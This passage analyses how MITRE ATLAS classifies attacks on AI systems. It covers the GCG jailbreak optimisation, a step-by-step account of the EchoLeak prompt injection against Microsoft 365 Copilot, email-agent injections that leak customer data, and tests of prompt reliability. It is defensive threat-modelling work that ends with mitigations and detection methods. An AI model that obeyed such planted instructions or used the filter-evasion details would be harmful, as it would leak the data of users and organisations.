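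But MITRE describes LLM Prompt Crafting as drawing on "acquired knowledge of the target generative AI system", which is very close to its definition of AI Attack Staging. In its case studies, MITRE also describes prompts "tailored" to Google's assistant Gemini and to Claude Code Action, a coding agent, but files them under Resource Development. If tailoring to a target distinguishes staging from general development, these prompts belong under AI Attack Staging.

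The split is hardest to justify when a program searches for the jailbreak. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which MITRE cites, Zou, Wang and colleagues looked for a string of tokens r to add to a request x that the model would normally refuse. They chose r to minimise

−Σ log p(y*_t given x, r, y*₁, …, y*_{t−1})

where y* is the opening of an answer that complies. This is a targeted adversarial attack with tokens in place of pixels. The team ran the search on open-weight models and then tried the results on commercial ones, so the open models served as proxies. Create Proxy AI Model covers every kind of AI, so an analyst would record the proxy under AI Attack Staging but the string made with it under Resource Development.

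MITRE's jailbreak entry also overlaps with Manipulate AI Model, since both cover changing an open-weight model's weights to remove its refusals. An analyst could therefore file making an "uncensored" model under Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation, Persistence or AI Attack Staging.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Copilot looks up passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Researchers at Aim Security found the weakness and published their findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. MITRE's case study divides the attack into 12 steps.

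| Step | What happens | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers write instructions meant to pass Microsoft's injection filter | LLM Prompt Crafting | Resource Development (2) |
| 2 | They place the instructions in a business-like email that Copilot is likely to retrieve | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development (2) |
| 3 | They set up a server to receive the data | Stage Capabilities | Resource Development (2) |
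| 4 | They send the email to an employee | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Initial Access (3) |
| 5 | The harmless-looking wording avoids suspicion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Defense Evasion (8) |
| 6 | The email enters the database that Copilot searches | RAG Poisoning | Persistence (6) |
| 7 | The employee uses Copilot, which retrieves the email | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | Execution (5) |
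| 8 | Copilot gathers confidential information | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Collection (12) |
| 9 | Copilot's answer hides the email's role and uses a link format that the link filter misses | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation | Defense Evasion (8) |
| 10 | The answer includes an image whose web address contains the information | LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration (15) |
| 11 | The employee's software requests the image through a permitted Microsoft Teams route | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Exfiltration (15) |
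| 12 | The company could lose confidential data | External Harms | Impact (16) |

After the fourth step, the attacker only has to wait. The software fetches the image automatically, so the employee doesn't need to click a link. Copilot reads the planted text on its own and the attacker receives only the image request, so the attacker never queries the company's model.

None of the 12 steps belongs to AI Model Access, even though the attacker's text reaches the model and changes its output. MITRE's definition of that tactic includes access as "a means to input data to the model", which describes the email well. The closest of the four access techniques is Physical Environment Access, because an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign also controls something the system will pick up and may never see the model's answer. ATLAS has no equivalent technique for someone who can put text where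 a model will read it. NIST covers this situation with its category of resource control.

MITRE doesn't apply the boundary consistently either. In a case study on Slack AI, an assistant that searches workplace messages, a researcher planted instructions by posting them in a public channel. MITRE records sending messages in public channels as AI Model Access. In both attacks, an outsider's message ended up in a database that the assistant searched. The Slack researcher had to be able to post in the workspace, but this is access to a message channel, much like being able to email an employee.

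AI Attack Staging is missing from the EchoLeak case for a different reason. The first two steps prepare an attack on one product, but the case study classifies them under techniques for language models, which belong to Resource Development. The case study also has no step for testing. The email had to get past an injection filter, a link filter and a restriction on where images could come from, so the researchers presumably tried many versions on a copy of Copilot they were allowed to use.

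### An attacker's own account as a test bench

Because many applications share the same few commercial models, an attacker can use their own account with the provider for both AI-specific tactics without the victim seeing it. The account gives them AI Model Inference API Access and a place to carry out Verify Attack.

Such an account is usually better than a proxy for testing attacks, because the attacker practises on the same parameters that the victim's application uses. But an application also has a system prompt, documents, filters and rules for handling the answer. In the earlier notation d(f(c(x))), the account provides the model f but not the processing before it (c) or after it (d). EchoLeak's main obstacles were in c and d, so practising on the model alone would have been of limited use.

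A subscription to the same product is more useful because it includes many of the same filters. If an agent's code is public, the attacker can run a copy of the whole system. In the Claude Code Action case, researchers studied the agent's code, found that one of its tools ran outside a protective barrier, and attacked a workflow in their own laboratory. MITRE lists no technique from either AI-specific tactic for this case.

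Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may work once and fail the next time. An attacker can measure a prompt's reliability by testing it repeatedly. If it succeeds in all of 30 independent trials, the attacker can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 10% of the time, because a prompt that failed 10% of the time would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). This estimate applies to the victim's system only if that system behaves like the test system. Knowing a prompt's reliability is especially useful for indirect injection, where a failed attempt may produce no error message and the planted text may alert a defender.

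An attacker can also use their own account to find mistakes that a victim's model is likely to make. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can collect these invented names, publish malicious packages under them, and wait for another user's model to recommend one. Different models sometimes invent the same name, so the attacker doesn't have to query the victim's model. MITRE puts the search for invented names under Discovery (position 10), which it defines as exploring the victim's environment, although the attacker may have queried only a public chatbot. It puts publishing the packages under Resource Development (position 2), so the attacker's first step appears later in the matrix than the second.

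### Testing and rewriting prompts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. This gap is evidence that crafting and testing an attack on a language model form one process, as they do in black-box attacks on classifiers.

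MITRE's descriptions support this view. LLM Prompt Crafting allows for an attacker who revises a prompt until it works consistently, and the jailbreak entry describes attackers who revise prompts until they succeed. An analyst who also records the testing as Verify Attack has to move from position 2 to position 13 and back for each new version. Recording only LLM Prompt Crafting leaves out the attacker's queries, which may be the part a defender could have noticed.

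Sometimes the attacker tests prompts on the victim's own system. In one case study, researchers searched for companies that used an AI agent to answer customers' emails by writing to support addresses and checking the automatic replies for signs of an agent. They then sent a prompt that asked any agent reading it to reply to an address they had chosen. The reply confirmed that an agent was present and could send email. Further messages revealed a file of customer accounts and a tool for reading sales records. The researchers then wrote a new prompt that made the agent send them the accounts and the sales records. MITRE records LLM Prompt Crafting twice in this case, once for the prompt that checked for an agent and once for the prompt that took the data.

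This case also includes AI Model Access, because the researchers exchanged messages with the agent. An indirect injection can therefore involve a lot of interaction with the victim's model or, as in EchoLeak, none. The amount of interaction matters more to a defender than whether the attacker typed the malicious text or planted it, because the defender can notice a series of attempts only when the attacker exchanges messages with the model.

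### AI as the attacker's tool

Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) and Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) are the only techniques in AI Attack Staging, apart from sub-techniques, created after 2021. MITRE added them in October and November 2025. Its definition of the tactic refers to preparing an attack "on the target AI model", but neither technique requires a target AI model. Generate Malicious Commands is labeled only "enterprise", so MITRE doesn't classify it as specific to attacks on AI systems.

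The case study for that technique involves APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The group sent phishing emails from a compromised official account, with an attachment containing malware called LAMEHUG. The malware sent requests in ordinary language to Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model hosted on Hugging Face, which returned commands to collect information about the computer and search its folders for files to steal. According to MITRE, commands generated this way may be harder to detect because they keep changing, and the requests to the model can blend in with normal traffic.

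The attackers used Qwen as a tool and didn't attack an AI model. The malware requested the commands after it had started running on the victim's computer, so they weren't preparation in the usual sense either. Execution would describe that step better than AI Attack Staging.

The case for including Generate Deepfakes is stronger, because an attacker may create a false face to fool an identity check that uses a model. MITRE labels the technique both "predictive" and "enterprise." But many deepfakes are meant to deceive people. MITRE cites a fraud in which criminals targeted an employee of the engineering company Arup by impersonating its chief financial officer, and the company reportedly lost $25 million.

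In another case, the group Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to sell access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Its customers got past the service's filters and generated abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. MITRE records the image generation as AI Attack Staging. This case did include an attack on an AI service, but that attack had already succeeded when the users made the images, which were its purpose and not preparation for a later attack.

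A broad reading of MITRE's definition could support the current arrangement, but the tactic would then no longer be specific to AI, and it would be hard to explain why ATT&CK has no counterpart. The definition's first sentence mentions tailoring an attack to the target "system", not specifically to a model. That wording covers a cloned voice of a particular executive and commands written for a particular computer, but it also covers a phishing email written for a particular accountant, which MITRE files elsewhere.

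Four of the six techniques in AI Attack Staging are labelled "realized", and two of those four are the additions. Filtering by maturity therefore makes attacks on models look better documented than they are. Prompts tailored to a particular language model fit the tactic's definition much better than the additions do, but the tactic doesn't include them.

### Access and preparation in two other kill chains

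Two recent sequences of attack stages were built around language-model applications instead of adding them to an older matrix. Brodt and colleagues call prompts that behave like malware "promptware" and divide such an attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain, published in September 2025, has five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist, and impact. It also has a loop for attackers who repeat or redirect an attack on an agent.

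| Activity | ATLAS | Promptware kill chain | NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the system | Reconnaissance (1) or Discovery (10) | Reconnaissance, stage 3 | Recon, stage 1 |
| Writing the prompt | Resource Development (2) | Initial access, stage 1 | No separate stage |
| Testing the prompt | AI Attack Staging (13) or Resource Development (2) | No stage | Partly recon, stage 1 |
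| Getting the text to the model | Usually Initial Access (3) | Initial access, stage 1 | Poison, stage 2 |

Brodt and colleagues start their first stage when the attacker acts to inject a prompt, for example by sending a calendar invitation, and end it when the text enters the model's context. This stage includes methods for constructing a prompt that gets past filters, so preparation counts as part of entry. Reconnaissance comes later because it is done through the injected prompt rather than directly by the attacker. An attacker who writes a malicious web page may know nothing about the application that loads it, but the injected instructions can make the model list the files and tools it has available.

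That differs from older attacks, but it seems to be uncommon. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 incidents and studies and mark reconnaissance in only one. They explain that attackers often decide the later steps while writing a prompt for a particular application. In those attacks, the most important reconnaissance happens before the first stage of their sequence, so the sequence doesn't include it.

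This also limits what Brodt and colleagues can conclude from counting stages. They report that attacks in 2023 typically involved two or three stages, while those in 2025 and early 2026 routinely involved four or more. The increase shows that attackers can do more once their text has reached a model, but not whether they also spend more time studying and testing, because that extra work would be counted in the first stage or not at all.

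EchoLeak illustrates the difference. Brodt and colleagues divide the attack into four stages: entry through an email, privilege escalation through Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved text, persistence through the stored email, and finally data theft. They don't give separate stages to the three preparatory steps in MITRE's version. The two accounts also disagree about privilege escalation, which Brodt and colleagues define as jailbreaking. MITRE records no jailbreak in this case. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages aren't always sharp and that attackers may skip or combine stages.

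NVIDIA's sequence is closer to the Lockheed Martin kill chain. In the recon stage, the attacker finds out how outside data can reach the model and may probe the system to see how it responds. The researchers who questioned the email agent before their main attack did this kind of probing. Recon could also include practice on an attacker's own account. In the poison stage, the attacker puts malicious input where the model will process it. The sequence has no separate stage for writing the prompt, although the attacker has to write it before planting it.

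Neither sequence has a separate stage for model access. Both focus on how the attacker's text gets into the model's input, which suits indirect injection because the attacker may never receive an answer. But an attacker who copies a classifier or searches for an adversarial image needs the model's answers, so a sequence without model access would omit a necessary step.

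## The order in which recorded attacks take their steps

The steps in ATLAS's case studies show how closely the matrix's column order matches the attacks MITRE has recorded. The July 2026 data file contains 68 case studies, numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0067.

MITRE selects the recorded attacks because it considers them worth describing. Many are researchers' own exercises, and some steps describe what an adversary could have done next. Counts from these records therefore show how MITRE describes attacks, and can't be used to estimate how often attackers work in a particular way.

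### How often the two tactics appear

In the table below, a case counts towards a tactic if at least one of its steps has that tactic. If a case has both tactics, the one that appears earlier in its list of steps counts as first.

| Tactics in the case study | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both, with AI Model Access first | 11 |
| Both, with AI Attack Staging first | 3 |
| AI Model Access only | 14 |
| AI Attack Staging only | 10 |
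| Neither | 30 |

AI Model Access appears in 28 cases and AI Attack Staging in 24. When both appear, access usually comes first, as it does in the matrix.

The 30 cases with neither tactic are mostly recent additions. MITRE's case numbers roughly follow the order in which it added the cases. Of the first 15 cases, eight have both tactics and only one has neither. Of the other 53, six have both and 29 have neither.

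Much of this change comes from how MITRE classifies attacks on language models. In 25 cases the attacker's steps include LLM Prompt Crafting, which belongs to Resource Development, and none of them has a step in AI Attack Staging. If prompt crafting counted as staging, AI Attack Staging would appear in 49 cases instead of 24, and only 12 cases would have neither staging nor AI Model Access. The evidence on order would also be weaker, since access would come first in 13 of the 21 cases with both tactics and staging would come first in eight.

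The count also depends on which techniques existed when MITRE wrote each case. In two of the three cases where staging comes first, someone makes a deepfake and then presents it to an identity check. In the older tax-authority case, criminals similarly bought photographs of their victims, used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and showed the videos to a face-recognition system. MITRE records their software under Resource Development, so that case counts as "AI Model Access only". The two newer cases date from November 2025, the month after MITRE created the Generate Deepfakes technique.

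Three of the 14 cases with both tactics switch between them more than once, which a count of first appearances doesn't show. In an exercise against a face-identification service, for example, a team queried the service's API, trained a proxy model, used it to design a pattern, printed the pattern and placed it in front of a camera. The case study lists one access step for the API and another, after the staging, for the camera.

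Three other cases have a single early access step, but its description shows that the researchers also used their access during later stages. In one of these, the Kaspersky exercise, they had the detector available throughout. The first case study has no access step, even though the researchers adjusted their inputs by querying a model until it gave the wrong answer.

### Where the column order holds

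The order of the matrix matches how most of these attacks begin and end. Of the 68 cases, 54 begin with Reconnaissance or Resource Development (positions 1 and 2), and 47 end with Impact (position 16).

The order of the columns in between matches the order of recorded steps much less closely. Only 12 cases never move back to an earlier column, and one of those has a single step. This is a strict test, especially for long cases, but the positions of the two AI-specific tactics also match poorly on easier tests.

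MITRE lists Initial Access third among the ATLAS tactics and AI Model Access fourth. Of the 28 cases with a model access step, 7 have an Initial Access step before it. Another 11 have one only afterwards, often because the attacker gets in by fooling the model. The other 10 have no Initial Access step.

AI Attack Staging is the 13th column of the matrix, and eight tactics separate it from AI Model Access. In 13 of the 24 cases that include staging, the attacker uses none of those eight before reaching it. Only two cases have a Collection step before staging, which is the order that best fits staging's late position. In 18 of the 24 cases, the attacker uses a tactic from an earlier column after the first staging step, usually because they still have to deliver what they have prepared.

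Only two of the 14 cases with both tactics follow the matrix columns from left to right throughout. One is the Microsoft exercise in which an automated system kept altering an image until a model misread it. That case study fits the order because MITRE describes the whole repeated process as one step. The other is the Storm-2139 case, in which the staging step was the goal of the attack rather than preparation for it.

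### Queries, a replica and transferred inputs

In 2020 Wallace and colleagues attacked commercial machine translation services. MITRE divides their work (AML.CS0005) into nine steps.

| Step | What happened | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The researchers read papers to identify the services' datasets and model designs | Search Open Technical Databases | Reconnaissance (1) |
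| 2 | They gathered similar datasets | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development (2) |
| 3 | They gathered similar model designs | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models | Resource Development (2) |
| 4 | They sent sentences to a public application and kept the translations | AI Model Inference API Access | **AI Model Access (4)** |
| 5 | They trained a replica on the sentence pairs | Train Proxy via Replication | **AI Attack Staging (13)** |
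| 6 | The replica showed that an adversary could steal the owner's intellectual property | External Harms | Impact (16) |
| 7 | They used the replica to craft inputs that also fooled the real services | Black-Box Transfer | **AI Attack Staging (13)** |
| 8 | The inputs caused wrong words, vulgar translations and missing sentences | Evade AI Model | Impact (16) |
| 9 | Such errors could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust | Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact (16) |

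The sequence moves back only once, from step 6 to step 7. A less strict test than requiring no backward moves is to count how many pairs of steps from different columns are in column order. A random sequence would have about half its pairs in order. This attack has 30 of 31, so it matches the matrix well.

The single exception arises because the steps are listed in a single sequence. The theft of intellectual property and the adversarial inputs both follow from the replica, and neither depends on the other, but the list implies that the theft led to the inputs. MITRE lists the copying once, as a staging technique, and adds the theft as a separate harm, which is a sensible way to record a copy that serves two purposes.

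### A stolen model before an exposed API

In the Azure exercise (AML.CS0010), Microsoft's red team first broke into a network and later attacked a model through its API.

| Step | What the team did | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Search Open Technical Databases | Reconnaissance (1) |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Valid Accounts | Initial Access (3) |
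| 3 | Found the model file and the training data | AI Artifact Collection | Collection (12) |
| 4 | Took both out of the network | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Exfiltration (15) |
| 5 | Crafted adversarial data offline | White-Box Optimization | **AI Attack Staging (13)** |
| 6 | Reached the target model through an exposed API | AI Model Inference API Access | **AI Model Access (4)** |
| 7 | Tested the data on the production system | Verify Attack | **AI Attack Staging (13)** |
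| 8 | Sent the data again to achieve its goal | Evade AI Model | Impact (16) |

Here 22 of the 27 pairs are in column order, and staging begins before the recorded access. The team had the model file, so it didn't need the API until it wanted to test the result. It had to take the file out of the network before working offline, so Exfiltration came before AI Attack Staging, the opposite of their order in the matrix.

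The Azure case shows staging before access only because MITRE did not record a Full AI Model Access step when the team obtained a copy of the model. MITRE does record that step in a newer case study (AML.CS0058), in which researchers recovered model files from the Google Photos app, and places it after the exfiltration and before the crafting. If the Azure case included the same step, access would come before staging in 12 of the 14 cases with both tactics, and both exceptions would be deepfakes. The Azure case is therefore weak evidence that attackers can prepare an attack on a model without access to it. It is better evidence that the position of access in the matrix is misleading, because the missing step would take the attack from position 15 back to position 4.

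### Data that other companies' models learn from

VirusTotal is a website where people submit suspicious files, which security companies can study. In AML.CS0002, someone used it to spread misleading examples of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment.

| Step | What happened | ATLAS technique | Tactic and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person obtained a tool that rewrites a program's code | Obtain Capabilities | Resource Development (2) |
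| 2 | They made "mutant" versions of a common ransomware program | Craft Adversarial Data | **AI Attack Staging (13)** |
| 3 | They uploaded the mutants to VirusTotal | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access (3) |
| 4 | The mutants contaminated data that detection models learn from | Training Data Poisoning | Persistence (6) |

Several security companies began classifying the files as that family of ransomware, even though most of the files wouldn't run. Only four of the six pairs of steps are in column order, because the preparation comes before both the upload and the poisoning.

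The record has no AI Model Access step, and the attack didn't require one. The person added files to a shared pool, and the companies trained their models on them. As in other poisoning cases, the record doesn't list the training as a separate step.

In the split-view case, MITRE files even the making of the poisoned images under Persistence. The VirusTotal case shows the order of the steps more clearly because it uses Persistence only for what happens after the upload.

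### Two studies of attack phases

An attack also falls somewhere on a second timeline, the life of the victim's model, which runs from data collection through training and testing to use. Tidjon and Khomh (2022) used this timeline in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, where they mapped the techniques in 89 attack scenarios to phases of the model's life. They list 15 scenarios from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm involving AI) and 13 from the research literature, which leaves one unaccounted for. They separately searched 854 machine-learning code repositories for known software flaws.

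They found that attackers most often targeted the testing, inference, training and data collection phases. This fits the three cases above, since the VirusTotal attack affected data collection and training while the other two ended at inference. But these four phases cover most of a model's life, so the finding doesn't narrow the problem down much. Only about a sixth of the scenarios came from ATLAS, so the result is a poor guide to ATLAS cases.

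Three years later, a team with some of the same members repeated the exercise with more automation. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed literature. AI agents built on one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models extracted techniques, vulnerabilities and phases from more than 300 scientific articles.

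The 2025 paper gives two versions of its main result. The abstract reports that the dominant techniques fall disproportionately on pretraining and inference, while the introduction gives the same four phases as the 2022 paper, in the same order. The paper also lists GPT-2, a transformer, as an example of a convolutional neural network, so some of its classifications may need checking.

Even without these problems, a change between the two studies would be hard to interpret, because incident reports made up about two thirds of the first collection and research papers made up nearly 60% of the second. Researchers choose attacks that they can carry out and publish, while criminals have other priorities. An increase in attacks on pretraining could therefore reflect what researchers now study.

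The phases and the ATLAS columns cannot replace each other. A phase shows when in the model's life the attack takes effect, but not when the adversary prepared it. In the Azure case, steps 5 to 8 all concern a model already in production, so a phase label would not distinguish offline crafting from the final attack. The columns separate those steps but leave out the training run in the VirusTotal case.

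### A vocabulary or a timetable

A defender of ATLAS can reply that the columns name attackers' purposes and were never meant to show a sequence. MITRE's description of the ATT&CK tactics as "unordered" supports this reading, as do two definitions in ATLAS. MITRE notes that attackers often combine Execution techniques with those of "all other tactics", and that they use Defense Evasion "throughout their compromise".

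Other definitions suggest an order more strongly. The definitions of Reconnaissance and Resource Development both refer to "other phases of the adversary lifecycle". According to the definition of Collection, the "next goal after collecting data" is frequently to steal the data or use it to stage future operations.

Experienced readers take the tactics as a sequence. When Tidjon and Khomh explain ATT&CK, they describe attackers who finish their preparations, gain initial access, run malicious code and then try to persist. They count only reconnaissance and resource development as "pre-attack". If they apply the same division to ATLAS, AI Attack Staging belongs to the attack itself, even though MITRE defines it as preparation.

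The reply's main point is still right. MITRE gives the order of an attack in the case study, so a case that moves back and forth between columns is not a mistake. Readers can learn what happened first from the steps, but not from the position numbers, except perhaps at the two ends of the matrix.

The terms in a vocabulary also have to be used consistently, however, and the case studies use some of them inconsistently in ways that affect the counts. MITRE records preparation as staging in a case involving a malware detector and as resource development in one involving a chatbot. It lists full access after one model theft but not after another. These inconsistencies matter more than the column order because they affect any comparison of incidents, even one that ignores sequence.

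### Attacks as directed graphs

A directed graph can show branches, joins and loops in an attack, which a simple list of steps can't. Each point in the graph is a step, and an arrow from one step to another means that the first makes the second possible. Two arrows leaving the same step form a branch. Two arrows entering the same step form a join, which can mean that the step requires both earlier steps or that either is enough, so the graph has to mark which. An arrow that returns to an earlier step forms a loop.

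MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has a tool of this kind called Attack Flow. According to MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts*, version 4 helps defenders turn evidence from an incident into "connected flows" and explain decisions to technical staff and executives.

The ATLAS data file already has the beginnings of such a graph. Each step in a case study has a field that can list more than one next step. But in 67 of the 68 cases, MITRE links the steps in a single line, and no step in any case leads back to an earlier one.

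The exception is AML.CS0066, in which researchers at the security company Radware hid instructions in an email to a ChatGPT user. Once ChatGPT followed them, the attack split into two branches. In one, ChatGPT collected private information from the mailbox and sent it to the researchers. In the other, it gathered the addresses of the user's contacts and sent those contacts the malicious instructions. A single list would have had to put one branch first, although neither depends on the other.

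Redrawn as a graph, the Azure exercise looks like this:

- **The theft:** gathering information leads to entering the network, then to finding the model and data, taking them out, and crafting adversarial data offline.
- **The API:** a second arrow leads from gathering information to the exposed API. No arrow joins the API and the crafting.
- **The test:** arrows from the crafted data and from the API meet at Verify Attack, which needs both.
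- **The result:** if the test succeeds, an arrow leads to the final attack. If it fails, an arrow leads back to the crafting.

The return arrow is an assumption, since MITRE doesn't say whether any test failed. The arrow from information gathering to the API is also an assumption. If the team could reach the API only from inside the network, that arrow should start at the network entry instead. MITRE's list doesn't show whether this was the case, but an analyst drawing the graph would notice the gap and could ask the team.

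The graph also shows that the team could have gained API access before staging the attack, although the white-box crafting did require the stolen model. After gathering information, the team had to enter the network, find the model, take it out and craft the attack, in that order. It could have opened the API connection before any of these steps or after the last, which gives five possible sequences. API access comes before crafting in four of them, and after it in the one the case study records. If the API was reachable only from inside the network, four sequences remain, and access comes before crafting in three.

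Graphs have drawbacks, which may explain why MITRE rarely uses branches. A public report often gives the events in order without explaining which ones depended on others, so an analyst may have to guess the dependencies. A graph of one attack also can't serve as an index to all known techniques, which is the main use of the matrix. Labeling each point in the graph with an ATLAS technique links it to the matrix, but any inconsistency in how MITRE assigns those labels will also appear in the graph.

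## Where a defender can see or interrupt preparation

Blocking a step stops an attack only if the attacker has no other way to complete the attack. Most techniques in the two AI-specific tactics are alternatives to one another. An attacker who can't search for an adversarial input through the API may craft one on a proxy model, and an attacker who can't copy the target may use a published model as the proxy. The defender also has to know about the step or prevent it in advance, which is difficult when it happens on the attacker's own machines.

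### Steps that leave traces

| What the adversary does | What the victim could find |
|---|---|
| Searches for an adversarial input through the API | Hundreds to millions of queries, many of them similar |
| Trains a proxy on the target's answers | Hundreds or thousands of queries |
| Tests a finished input on the target | A few queries |
| Alters a scene in front of a camera | The altered object in the recorded images |
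| Steals a model | Records of network traffic and file access |
| Alters a model in the victim's storage | A file that no longer matches the original |
| Publishes poisoned training data | The data itself, before anyone trains on it |
| Generates commands with a language model | Network traffic, if malware on the victim's computer sends the requests |
| Downloads a public model or dataset | Nothing, unless the victim hosts the file |
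| Trains a proxy on gathered data | Nothing |
| Crafts or tests an input on a proxy or stolen copy | Nothing |
| Makes a deepfake | Nothing |

How much staging a defender can see depends largely on the adversary's access. Someone with the model's parameters can prepare an attack in private, while someone with only an API account has to query the target or find a good enough proxy.

### The mitigations in ATLAS

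In the July 2026 data file, MITRE links 21 of its 37 mitigations to techniques or sub-techniques under the two tactics. The table separates measures that hinder or reveal preparation from those that deal with the finished attack. This division is an interpretation, because MITRE doesn't record when a measure takes effect. "Input defences" stands for four measures that MITRE links to every form of Craft Adversarial Data: hardening the model (for example by adversarial training), using several models together, cleaning up inputs, and detecting adversarial inputs.

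| Technique or sub-technique | Hinders or reveals preparation | Deals with the finished attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Model Inference API Access** | Control access to the live model; log its use | None |
| **AI-Enabled Product or Service** | Log its use | None |
| **Physical Environment Access** | None | Use several kinds of sensor |
| **Full AI Model Access** | Control access to stored models and data; keep models off customers' devices | None |
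| **Create Proxy AI Model** | Withhold technical information; withhold models and datasets; reduce output detail; limit queries; control access to the live model | None |
| Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts | Withhold technical information; withhold models and datasets | None |
| Train Proxy via Replication | Reduce output detail; limit queries; log use | None |
| Use Pre-Trained Model | Withhold technical information | None |
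| **Manipulate AI Model** | Control access to stored models and data; run red-team exercises | Test the model; check signatures |
| Poison AI Model | Control access to stored models and data; clean training data; record where data came from; run red-team exercises | Test the model; check signatures |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Control access to stored models and data; run red-team exercises | Test the model; check signatures |
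| Embed Malware | None | Check signatures |
| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | None | None |
| **Verify Attack** | Reduce output detail; limit queries; control access to stored and live models | None |
| **Craft Adversarial Data** | Reduce output detail; limit queries; control access to the live model | Input defences; test the model |
| White-Box Optimization | Control access to stored models and data; keep models off customers' devices | Input defences |
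| Black-Box Optimization | Reduce output detail; limit queries; control access to the live model | Input defences |
| Black-Box Transfer | None | Input defences |
| Manual Modification | Limit queries | Input defences |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | None | Input defences; test the model |
| **Generate Deepfakes** | None | Use several kinds of sensor; detect deepfakes |
| **Generate Malicious Commands** | Train the model to refuse; filter its prompts and answers | None |

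Black-Box Transfer has no mitigation that acts before the input arrives. Some measures make the proxy harder to build, but if the adversary uses a published model, MITRE suggests only withholding technical information about the target. For Black-Box Optimization, MITRE describes adversarial input detection as monitoring query patterns, so it can also reveal the preparation.

MITRE has not yet linked a mitigation to Modify Prompt Construction Logic, the sub-technique it added in July, although checking a model file's signature should also reveal a changed template inside it. MITRE links query limits to techniques that use API access, but not to API access itself. That is reasonable, since a company that sells access wants people to have it.

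### Limits on queries and output

If an attack needs Q queries and each account may send r a day, an adversary with m accounts needs Q/(r·m) days. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one account would take 12 days to send the 11,550 queries in the median score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and more than seven years to send the 2.7 million in their label-only attack. With 100 accounts, the score-based attack would take less than a day and the label-only attack 27 days. Testing a finished input takes only a few queries, so the limit wouldn't affect it.

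Query limits are therefore most useful when accounts are hard to obtain. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's reports on distillation campaigns. The largest campaign averaged several hundred exchanges per account per day, which a strict limit might have slowed. Another forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop that campaign would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

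MITRE suggests reducing output detail by showing fewer results, using broader categories, adding randomness, or rounding numbers. This can greatly increase the number of queries a search takes, as the difference between 11,550 and 2.7 million shows. But HopSkipJump later made label-only attacks possible with far fewer queries, and rounding can leave the signs of a model's weights intact, which may be enough to build a proxy. Honest customers also lose information they may need, for example to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. The measure does little against distillation, which needs only the model's text.

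### Withholding information and checking provenance

MITRE advises companies to limit the connection between what they publish and what they use in production. Withholding a model's architecture makes it harder for an attacker to build a proxy model whose gradients point in the same direction as the target's. This helps less when attacks built on public models already transfer well to the target. A company also can't take back a paper or dataset that others have downloaded.

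Controlling access to the stored model is the most direct defence against white-box crafting, but it can't help a company that runs an unmodified public model. A model inside a phone app is also hard to protect, so MITRE suggests keeping models off customers' devices.

Provenance checks establish where a model or dataset came from and whether anyone has changed it. A digital signature shows that a file is unchanged since someone signed it, but not that the signer was honest or that the training data was clean. People can also trust the wrong source. In one MITRE case study, a researcher created accounts on Hugging Face, a public model repository, in the names of real organisations. Employees of those organisations asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to any models they uploaded and could replace them with malicious versions.

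Scanning files for malicious code can fail too. In another case, attackers uploaded deliberately damaged model files to Hugging Face. The malicious code ran before the damage stopped the file from loading, but the scanner didn't flag it because it had to read the whole file first, and the damage prevented that. Hugging Face removed the models and updated the scanner.

### Detecting a search from similar queries

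A long search gives the defender many chances to notice it. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of recognising any one query as part of an attack, a single finished input evades it 99.9% of the time. An adversary who sends 11,550 queries avoids detection with probability 0.999¹¹⁵⁵⁰, or about 1 in 100,000, assuming the chances are independent.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking for similar images among a customer's past queries. Their detector converts each image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike have similar numbers. It measures the average distance from a new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the distance is too small, the provider closes the account. The team set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images.

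In tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, two label-only attacks eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections on average and the other 6,377. If the adversary loses an account with every detection, even the attack with fewer detections requires hundreds of accounts. The adversary can disguise the queries by rotating or brightening each image, but such attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

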